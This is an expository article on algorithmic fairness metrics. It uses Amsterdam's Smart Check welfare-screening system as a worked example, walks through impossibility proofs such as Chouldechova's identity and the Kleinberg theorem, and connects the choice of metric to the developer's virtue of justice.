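# Fairness metrics, developer virtue and the moral basis of bias mitigation in AI

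## What fairness metrics and developer virtues are

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, sort or select people treat them fairly. Much of it concerns predictive systems, which learn from past cases to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, a defendant will reoffend or a patient has a disease. Such a system can be accurate on average and still make more errors, or more serious ones, about one group than about another. Bias mitigation is any change to data, training or decision rules meant to reduce unfair differences in how a system treats people. The people who do this work usually guide it with fairness metrics, which are statistics they compare across groups. Some ethicists start instead from the character of the developers, especially the virtue of justice.

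### A welfare system in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's city government built a system called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look. According to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, the system draws on 15 data points and a city employee checks the result. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that spent eight months testing the model, says it gives each application a risk score and sends those above 0.56 to an investigator. The investigator can request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home. A flagged application can still be approved, but an investigation can be stressful or even traumatising.

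The city wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and it had already excluded gender, racial background and all other characteristics protected by anti-discrimination law from the model's 15 features. This seldom suffices, because other features can carry the same information, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A postcode, for instance, may reveal a good deal about ethnicity. In Amsterdam, the original model flagged 34.58 per cent of Dutch applicants and 53.04 per cent of non-Dutch applicants.

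Whether that gap is a bias, and which gap the city should close, depends on how the flags compare with the facts, which a two-by-two table can show. The counts below scale the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published to 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation needed | True negatives (TN): 393 Dutch, 226 non-Dutch | False positives (FP): 137 Dutch, 177 non-Dutch |
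| Investigation needed | False negatives (FN): 261 Dutch, 243 non-Dutch | True positives (TP): 209 Dutch, 354 non-Dutch |

Several rates follow from these four cells, and they differ only in which people stand above and below the line of the fraction.

| Quantity | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | about 47% | about 60% |
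| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | about 56% | about 41% |
| Share wrong among the flagged | FP / (FP + TP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positives among everyone | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Each group has a complaint. Non-Dutch applicants whose papers were in order were far more likely to be investigated than Dutch applicants whose papers were also in order. But among applicants under investigation, the Dutch were more likely to have been investigated by mistake. The well-known dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, involved the same kind of conflict. An engineer told to "remove the bias" still has to decide which of these gaps to close, and closing one can widen another.

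The city chose the measure in the last row. Its officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that this harm should be spread evenly across groups. The measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but it divides by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate divides only by the people who do not have the outcome. Non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, and about 1.7 times as likely on the false positive rate.

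### The metrics

In the formulas, Y = 1 means that a person has the outcome, Ŷ = 1 means that the system flags the person, S is the score and G is the group. The notation P(A | B) means the share of people with B who also have A.

The base rate, P(Y = 1 | G), is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome. Nearly all conflicts between fairness metrics arise because base rates differ between groups, though no metric requires them to be equal. Base rates are also less reliable than they look, because someone has to record the outcome. Amsterdam took its training data from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labels left room for subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers under the old process had flagged only around 7 per cent of beneficiaries. If those caseworkers were quicker to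 suspect foreigners, that suspicion is now part of the labels that everyone treats as correct when measuring the model.

The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G), is the share of people without the outcome in group G whom the system wrongly flags as having it. The false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G), is the share of people with the outcome in that group whom the system misses. When both rates are equal across groups, the system satisfies equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt and his co-authors proposed. People with the same outcome then have the same chance of being flagged whichever group they belong to, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b) for y = 0 and y = 1. Smart Check failed on both rates, since it also missed a larger share of the Dutch applications that needed investigating.

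Predictive parity requires that, among people flagged, the same share in each group actually has the outcome: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b). A flag is then equally reliable in both groups. For Smart Check, the shares were 60.40 per cent for Dutch applicants and 66.67 per cent for other applicants.

Many systems produce a score before anyone sets a threshold for decisions, and calibration within groups applies to the score itself. It requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g. For example, among people given a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent of those in each group must have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason for this requirement. If a score of 30 per cent meant a higher risk in one group than in another, officials using the scores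 would have an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently according to their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a looser definition, under which a score is calibrated when it carries the same risk in each group, even if that risk differs from the score.

Chouldechova warns that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a system flags 100 people in each of two groups, giving each person a score of 60 or 90 per cent, and in both groups exactly those percentages of people have the outcome. In the first group, 80 people have the lower score and 20 the higher, so 48 + 18 = 66 have the outcome. In the second, 20 have the lower score and 80 the higher, so 12 + 72 = 84 have it. The scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, but a flag is much more reliable in the second.

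Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires that the same share of each group be flagged or selected, regardless of actual outcomes: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). Chouldechova finds it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy it by selecting the same percentage of each group but choosing qualified candidates from one and unqualified candidates from the other. They also object that it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. For example, a flawless Smart Check would have flagged about 47 per cent of Dutch and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants, which satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity.

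All of these metrics compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express this as the inequality D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y). Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is how far apart they are in the respects that matter for the task. Mx and My are the chances of each decision that the system gives them, and D measures how far apart those chances are. With a yes-or-no decision and the simplest choice of D, two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of being flagged. What the rule requires therefore depends heavily on how d is defined. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply d, and want it to be public and open to revision, but they concede that obtaining such a measure is among the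 hardest parts of their framework. Individual fairness can also conflict with the group metrics. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of setting separate thresholds for two groups, which can equalize acceptance rates but may give different decisions to two nearly identical people from different groups.

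A system that flags nobody satisfies statistical parity, equalized odds and individual fairness, but it is useless. The metrics therefore work as constraints on the search for a useful system, and most of them cannot be satisfied together. Mathematicians have proved that calibration and balanced error rates are incompatible whenever base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. Because developers have to choose, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes algorithmic fairness as a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one. The maxim "treat like cases alike" does not settle the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it, because one side took like cases to be people who behave alike and the other took them to be people who score alike.

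After developers pick a metric, other choices still affect whether a model is judged fair. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports experiments in which different metrics gave conflicting results for the same model and dataset, and the results also changed with the decision threshold and how the groups were defined. Amsterdam's officials also had to choose which groups to compare. They had figures broken down by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, and they tried to correct only the differences by citizenship.

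### Where developers can intervene

Developers can reduce a gap by changing the data, the training or the decisions that follow from the model's output. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, Hort and colleagues reviewed 341 studies and counted 123 publications on methods that change the data, 212 on methods that change training and 56 on methods that adjust outputs, with some overlap.

Amsterdam changed the weights of past applications in its training data. Among those labelled "investigation worthy", the city gave more weight to applications from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications without that label. This weakened the association between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data. Changing the data happens before training, so it works with almost any kind of model, but *Statistical and Structural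 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that altered data can lose legitimate, predictive patterns.

Intervening in training means adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity the learning algorithm minimises, so that it trades accuracy against the chosen metric as it learns. Ferrara credits this approach with the best balance between the two, though it ties the method to one type of model. The last option is to change the decision threshold without changing the trained model. Amsterdam used a threshold of 0.56 for everyone. Raising it would have produced fewer flags, and so fewer wrongful investigations but more missed errors. Hardt and his co-authors show how to reach equalized odds by setting a different threshold for each group, sometimes with randomisation. This suits systems already in use because it requires no retraining, but the decision-maker must know each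 person's group and use it in the decision.

At all three points, a developer can meet the target without serving its purpose. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, considers a hiring system that must select equal numbers of men and women. "But there are a billion ways to achieve that," she says, and many of them may have little to do with why anyone wanted equal selection. In the case of Smart Check, the city could have equalized the false positive rate by wrongly flagging about 96 more Dutch applicants in every 1,000. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Weerts adds that a metric can show that a difference exists and how large it is, but not whether there was a good reason for it.

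### Rules and dispositions

Each metric becomes a rule once someone adopts it as a target. "Make the false positive rate equal for citizens and non-citizens" defines success in advance, and anybody with the four counts can check whether it has been met, whatever the engineer's motives. A virtue, by contrast, is a person's stable disposition to notice, judge, feel and act well in some area of life. An honest accountant notices when a true figure would mislead, minds that it would, and corrects it even when no auditor is likely to look. Her honesty also guides her in cases that no one foresaw when writing the accounting code.

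Applied to Amsterdam, the idea is that a good deal of judgment is needed before and after any metric is used. Someone has to question the caseworkers' labels, consider unfairness to parents as well as foreigners, and weigh a needless home visit against an undetected overpayment. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle call the capacity to judge what matters in a particular situation, and to act on it, practical wisdom. Relying on it makes fairness harder for an applicant to check. She can ask for an error rate and compare it with her neighbour's, but she can't inspect a developer's character, and two conscientious developers might well set different thresholds.

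Justice is the virtue most closely connected with bias mitigation, and the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff includes it in his framework of virtues for AI developers. Today people mostly apply the word to institutions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice as a Virtue* (2002) it originally described a person's character. On the usual modern understanding, a person acts unjustly when she distributes something good or bad among the members of a group on an arbitrary or unjustified basis. Whoever sets the threshold of a welfare system is distributing something bad, namely investigations and the mistakes that come with them. Honesty would lead a developer to report the error rates truthfully, and courage would lead her to report them to a manager who doesn't want to hear them, but neither virtue determines how the errors should be distributed.

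Aristotle contrasted justice with overreaching, the wish for more than one's share, and held that a just distribution is proportional: if one person contributes twice as much as another, her return should be twice as large. But somebody must decide what counts as a contribution, much as somebody must decide what makes two welfare applicants alike. Philosophers disagree about the basis for that decision. On a norm-prior account, the standards of justice come first, and a just person is someone who responds to them. On a virtue-prior account, nobody can state those standards fully without relying on a just person's judgment. If the norm-prior view is right, a just developer still needs a standard of fairness from somewhere, and so must still choose between the competing metrics.

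In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to detect, prevent and mitigate bias in their data, so many developers will have to choose how to do this whether or not anyone has settled what those choices should be based on. They could be based on explicit criteria, the dispositions of the people who do the work, or both, though some critics would look first to institutions and law. Proofs establish which metrics no system can satisfy at the same time, while tests on data and deployed systems show how large the conflicts are in practice and how a given correction affects real people. Deciding which differences between groups are wrong, and why, takes moral argument. Whether a developer's character, or an appeal to it, changes what she builds is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it through experiments, interviews and case studies of developers at work.

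## Proofs that fairness metrics conflict

Most conflicts between fairness metrics are arithmetic. The rates they compare are calculated from the same four counts in a two-by-two table, so a developer who fixes some rates also determines others. Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had already proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and shown that they could not all hold at once. The dispute over COMPAS revived the question in 2016. Chouldechova then proved a conflict for systems that produce yes-or-no flags, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved one for systems that produce scores.

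### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's result links four quantities within a single group: the base rate p, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Predictive parity means that two groups have the same PPV.

Take a group of N people, of whom pN have the outcome. The system misses a fraction FNR of them and flags the rest, so the number of true positives is

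TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

The PPV determines how many false positives come with them. If it is 80 per cent, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. In general,

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate divides this number by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds for any system that flags at least one person correctly. The term p / (1 − p) is the odds of the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the other terms on the right-hand side are equal, so the groups' false positive rates are proportional to their odds.

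Suppose Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. A system has a PPV of 80 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

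The identity gives the same false positive rates, 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group B. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of people with the outcome in each. Yet someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A, because the odds of having the outcome are 1 to 1 in Group A and 1 to 4 in Group B.

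Now suppose a developer has to make the false positive rates equal while keeping both false negative rates at 20 per cent. She could raise Group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent by flagging 160 of the 800 people without the outcome instead of 40. Only 160 of Group B's 320 flags would then be correct, so its PPV would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. She could instead lower Group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent, which would leave 25 wrong flags and raise its PPV to about 94 per cent. This would be better for Group A, but it requires a more accurate predictor, which she may not have. In both cases the groups' PPVs would differ, so predictive parity would fail.

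She might prefer to keep the PPV at 80 per cent in both groups and let the false negative rates differ. With that PPV, Group B's false positive rate cannot exceed 6.25 per cent, since even a system that caught all 200 people with the outcome would wrongly flag only 50 others. Group A's false positive rate would have to fall to 6.25 per cent or lower to match. The system could then catch at most 125 of the 500 people in Group A who have the outcome, and would miss at least 75 per cent of them.

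Chouldechova describes the same three options: give up equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or equal PPVs. She suggests that, in at least some cases, it may be best to give up equal PPVs, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. Under the other two options, a correction that helps people who do not reoffend can increase the disparity among people who do, and vice versa.

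Short statements of the result often leave out an exception. If the PPV is 100 per cent, the middle term of the identity is zero, and so is the false positive rate in every group. A system that never flags anyone wrongly could miss 30 per cent of the people with the outcome in each group and still satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds. Few systems that predict human behaviour come close to a PPV of 100 per cent.

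The identity also accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates in Amsterdam's Smart Check. The odds that an application needed investigating were about 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants, a ratio of 1.67. The ratio of the false positive rates was 1.70. A version of Smart Check with the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups would therefore have had almost the same gap. However, the odds are only as reliable as the caseworkers' labels used to calculate them.

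### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions for a system that gives each person a score between 0 and 1. The first is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the negative class, requires that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the positive class, requires the same for people with the outcome. The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. If defendants who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, they have done nothing to deserve the difference.

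According to the theorem, a system can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof starts from calibration, which means that if 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them have the outcome. The 100 scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so all the scores in the group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome, and the average score equals the group's base rate p.

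Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The group's overall average is a weighted mean of the two:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or y = 1 − [(1 − p) / p]x.

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so one pair of values has to satisfy the equation for both base rates. The equation is y = 1 − x for Group A and y = 1 − 4x for Group B. If people without the outcome average 0.1 in both groups, people with the outcome must average 0.9 in Group A but 0.6 in Group B. The only values that satisfy both equations are x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction, where everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1.

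If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and any point on them satisfies all three conditions. The simplest solution is to give everyone the base rate as a score, though this doesn't help a decision-maker identify who is at higher risk.

A better learning algorithm cannot remove this conflict, because the proof already assumes that the true risk is known for every combination of recorded characteristics. It also allows the system to use group membership and to assign scores partly at random. Raghavan (2024), who proved the theorem with Kleinberg and Mullainathan, stresses in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the obstacle is mathematical rather than computational. A judge who estimates risk without software faces it too, so replacing an algorithm with human judgment would not remove the conflict, though it may be a good idea for other reasons.

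### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Calibration and equal error rates can coexist, although people often summarise these results by saying that they cannot. The balance conditions concern average scores, whereas error rates depend on which scores fall above a threshold. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives a small counterexample with two groups of 50 people. In Group 1, 40 people have the outcome, and in Group 2, 10 do. The system flags everyone with the outcome, along with 2 of the 10 people without it in Group 1 and 8 of the 40 in Group 2. Both groups therefore have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 20 per cent.

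Every flagged person in Group 1 now gets a score of 40/42, every flagged person in Group 2 gets 10/18, and everyone else gets 0. These scores are calibrated, because 40 of the 42 people flagged in Group 1 have the outcome, as do 10 of the 18 in Group 2. A common threshold of 50 per cent reproduces the flags. So the scores are calibrated and the error rates at the threshold are equal, even though the base rates are 80 and 20 per cent.

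The balance conditions still fail, as the theorem requires. People with the outcome have an average score of about 0.95 in Group 1 and 0.56 in Group 2, and people without it have average scores of about 0.19 and 0.11. Predictive parity also fails, since the PPVs are 95 and 56 per cent. Chouldechova's identity rules out equal PPVs here whatever scores the developer chooses, because both groups have the same error rates and some of the flags are wrong.

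Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when such a combination exists. A decision-maker who considers a false positive k times as bad as a false negative should flag everyone whose calibrated score is at least k / (k + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Calibrated scores can produce a given set of flags at that threshold if, in each group, the share of people with the outcome is at least the threshold among those flagged and below it among those not flagged.

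The developer can meet this condition for Groups A and B after setting both error rates to 20 per cent in each group. Among flagged people, 80 per cent in Group A and 50 per cent in Group B have the outcome. Among unflagged people, 20 per cent and about 6 per cent do. If she uses these four percentages as scores, any threshold above 20 and up to 50 per cent will give the two groups equal error rates. A decision-maker who thinks a false positive is one and a half times as bad as a false negative would set the threshold at 60 per cent and flag nobody in Group B.

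Whether a solution exists therefore depends partly on how the decision-maker weighs the two errors and partly on the data. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative data enlarge the set of solutions, and warn that leaving information out can make the two criteria harder to reconcile. But in practice, according to the blog post, a system's learned scores will seldom yield equal error rates without adjustment, and the adjustment usually makes predictions worse for the group that the system predicts better. Raghavan adds that the method works only if the person using the scores applies the threshold mechanically, which may not be acceptable in settings such as a court.

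### The price of equalizing one error

A developer who wants both calibrated scores and balanced average scores across groups has to accept a weaker combination. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that she can keep the scores calibrated and equalize one kind of error across groups, but usually only by withholding information about randomly chosen people.

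They measure errors with average scores, as the balance conditions do. The false positive error is x, the average score of people without the outcome. The false negative error is 1 − y, the amount by which people with the outcome fall short of a score of 1. The equation for calibrated scores then becomes

1 − y = [(1 − p) / p]x.

In Group A, with a base rate of 50 per cent, the false negative and false positive errors are always equal. In Group B, with a base rate of 20 per cent, the false negative error is always four times the false positive error. Both errors can therefore match across the groups only when all of them are zero, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues states.

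Suppose the best calibrated scores available give Group A false positive and false negative errors of 0.15 each, while Group B's are 0.10 and 0.40. The developer wants equal false positive errors. She cannot improve Group A's scores, so she must make Group B's worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking members of Group B at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, 0.20. The scores remain calibrated because 20 per cent of a random sample of Group B have the outcome.

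If everyone in Group B received 0.20, the group's false positive error would be 0.20. The target of 0.15 lies halfway between that and the original 0.10, so the developer has to replace the scores of half the group:

(0.15 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.5.

As a result, Group B's false negative error rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the gap between the groups on that error grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Nobody in Group A gains anything. This is levelling down, and the people who lose useful scores are chosen at random.

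Sometimes even this is impossible. If Group A's false positive error had been 0.25, replacing every score in Group B would not have been enough to match it. Pleiss and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to equalize false positive errors on COMPAS data. Reich and Vijaykumar report that they removed COMPAS's error gaps while preserving calibration. The findings are compatible because Reich and Vijaykumar compare flags at a threshold, while Pleiss and colleagues compare average scores.

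Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if the original scores are the best available, no other calibrated method can reach the same equality with smaller errors than random replacement. A different method could spread the errors more evenly within Group B, but it could not reduce their total. The researchers conclude that it may be wiser to choose either calibration or equal errors than to pursue a weakened version of both. Where a system predicts one group badly, they recommend collecting more data or finding better predictors for that group, which can narrow the gap without harming the other group.

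### Statistical parity

Statistical parity, under which the system flags the same share of each group, conflicts with equalized odds for a different reason. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof. Write TPR for the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR. The share of a group that the system flags is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

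Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

difference in shares flagged = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

Statistical parity makes the left-hand side zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the system flags people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it, which is no better than random selection.

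Bargh and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 young workers. If the bank preselects 70 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not, in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds but preselects 43 per cent of the experienced workers and 34 per cent of the young ones. If it instead preselects 30 per cent of each group, still including 70 per cent of the good payers in both, it preselects 10 per cent of the experienced workers who would not repay and about 26 per cent of the young ones who would not. To satisfy equalized odds and also preselect equal shares of the two groups, the bank would have to preselect the same share of good and bad payers.

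This matters in practice because statistical parity is much easier to check, as it requires no information about actual outcomes, which organisations often lack. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends an equivalent test when an organisation uses profiles to select people for closer investigation, as Amsterdam did. They urge organisations to look at base rates before relying on such a test, because enforcing parity with an informative system can create a gap in error rates that nobody measures.

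Statistical parity, when applied to average scores, also conflicts with calibration. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same average. Perfect prediction does not remove the conflict, because perfect scores also average to the base rate.

Predictive parity is less demanding than full calibration, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that it can hold together with statistical parity. Suppose the system flags 200 people in each of Groups A and B, and 160 of those flags are correct in each. The shares flagged and the PPVs are then equal, but the system misses 340 of the 500 people with the outcome in Group A and only 40 of the 200 in Group B. If a flag led to medical treatment, most of the people in Group A who needed it would go without it.

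### Which combinations are possible

The table below applies when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

| Combination | Possible? | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | No, with one main exception | The system makes no wrong flags |
| Calibration and balance for both classes | No | None |
| Calibrated scores and equalized odds at one threshold | Sometimes | PPVs differ; depends on the threshold and the data |
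| Calibration and balance for one class | Sometimes | May require replacing scores at random |
| Predictive parity and one equal error rate | Yes | The other error rate differs |
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | Only with a useless system | Flags are unrelated to outcomes |
| Equal average scores and calibration | No | None |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | Yes | False negative rates differ |

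Smola and Smola prove the main conflicts together. They sort the metrics into three families according to what must be the same in both groups. Independence requires the same distribution of scores overall, separation requires the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and sufficiency requires that a given score carry the same risk. When base rates differ, only a score unrelated to the outcome satisfies independence and separation, only a perfect score satisfies separation and sufficiency, and no score satisfies independence and sufficiency. All three conflicts arise because a group's overall average combines the averages for people with and without the outcome in proportions set by the base rate. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), one of the later papers on how severe the conflict is, also treats the results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues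 as conflicts between sufficiency and separation.

Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, checked every combination of seven metrics for yes-or-no flags, counting equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates as separate metrics. They found that every pair can be satisfied together, as can five of the 35 sets of three, but no set of four can. This is partly because, once the base rates are fixed, each group's table has only two numbers left to vary, or four across the two groups, and each additional metric normally reduces how many can vary freely by one.

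Groups A and B illustrate two of the possible sets of three. In the original example, the groups have equal PPVs, equal false negative rates and the same ratio of false negatives to false positives, 1 to 1. After the developer raises Group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent, the groups have equal false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy (80 per cent). Another of the five sets combines statistical parity with equal false positive and false negative rates, which only a lottery can satisfy. This set still qualifies as possible under Defrance and De Bie's definition, which requires that the counts be free to vary over some range, because the lottery's odds can be adjusted.

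### What the proofs leave open

Such a proof constrains the statistics calculated from a dataset, whether or not the data are accurate. Chouldechova notes that reoffending data record only the people police catch. In the 2015 figures she cites, American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some defendants counted as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more readily than from another, a system with equal error rates in the data can have unequal ones in reality.

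Meeting a set of compatible metrics also does not prove that a system is fair. Smola and Smola show that, whenever two groups differ in their recorded characteristics, a system can pass any finite list of tests that compare group averages and still fail some further test. Their proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test measures the arrow along one direction, and the system passes if the result is zero. If every listed test gives zero, a new test along the arrow itself will detect a difference. The result holds even when the base rates are equal.

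The result is weaker than it may sound, because a further test of this kind need not matter morally. Two groups might differ in some obscure combination of age and postcode that harms nobody. Smola and Smola conclude that developers should choose criteria deliberately for the people affected. They suggest that the priority may be to equalize error rates for a criminal court, and to select the same share of each group for an employer. Those suggestions depend on views about punishment and employment rather than on the mathematics.

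How much a gap matters also depends on what happens to the people a system flags. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy that gives everyone with a high-risk flag the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties are twelve months and none, the gap of 15 percentage points means that people in Group A who do not reoffend receive penalties averaging 1.8 months longer than their counterparts in Group B. But some American courts use risk scores to decide who receives support. A wrong flag may then bring a benefit, and the people with most reason to complain may be those the system missed.

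Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. For Groups A and B, a developer can have equally reliable flags or equal false positive rates. She can use the identity to calculate exactly how much of one she must give up for the other, but she needs a moral reason to prefer either.

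## Later theory on how severe the conflict is

The classic proofs concern exact equality between groups, yes-or-no outcomes, and base rates that stay the same whatever the system does. Later researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and in some cases the conflict shrinks or disappears. Others have proved wider limits, which affect even a developer who cares about a single metric or checks a very long list of metrics.

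### Equality within a margin

A developer rarely needs two groups' error rates to match exactly, and may accept a difference within a tolerance set in advance. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, and a system has a PPV of 80 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent in both. Chouldechova's identity then gives false positive rates of 20 and 13.3 per cent, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. If the developer tolerates a gap of up to five points, she needs only five fewer false positives in the first group and four more in the second.

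| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 320 | |
| False positives | 95 | 84 | |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 19% | 14% | 5 points |
| PPV | 80.8% | 79.2% | 1.6 points |

The same tolerance helps much less with Groups A and B, whose base rates are 50 and 20 per cent. If PPVs and true positive rates stay around 80 per cent, the developer can let both measures differ between the groups by the full five points and still have a gap of about ten points between the false positive rates. She would need a better system, with PPVs of about 90 and 85 per cent, to reduce that gap to five points.

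Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated how much room a tolerance creates. Their formula uses overall accuracy in place of PPV. Let γ be the tolerance and Δp the gap in base rates. If accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates may each differ by up to γ across groups, then the two error rates within a group can be at most 2γ/Δp apart. The share of all possible pairs of error rates that meets this condition is

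4γ/Δp − 4γ²/Δp².

With a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 20, the share is 75 per cent, but half of those pairs belong to systems that do worse than chance.

For PPV they found no such formula, so they counted the workable combinations of rates on a grid of whole percentages. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were workable as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most were workable when both rates were near 50 per cent.

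Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, with 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. In 29 of these, they found a list of people to flag that kept all three metrics within a small margin, at least for some list lengths. However, they chose the people using recorded outcomes, which nobody has when making a real decision. The result therefore shows only that suitable lists exist, and they name finding a model that can produce one as the next step. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, had already built a method that adjusts a trained model's outputs to come as close as possible to satisfying statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together.

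Short lists also make the test easier to pass. If a system flags 5 per cent of people and 30 per cent of the flags are wrong, it wrongly flags only 1.5 per cent of all people. The false positive rates will usually be low in both groups and only a few points apart, even if one is several times the other. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset with base rates of 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, only lists containing between 5 and 10 per cent of the patients worked.

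Ordinary risk scores leave less room to satisfy both fairness criteria. Smola and Smola prove that if scores are calibrated and the groups' average scores differ by at most γ among people with the same outcome, the average error of the scores cannot exceed γ/Δp, where Δp is the gap in base rates. For Groups A and B and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is about 0.17, so the scores would have to be quite accurate. With a base-rate gap of 10 points, the limit is 0.5, which rules out almost no calibrated scores.

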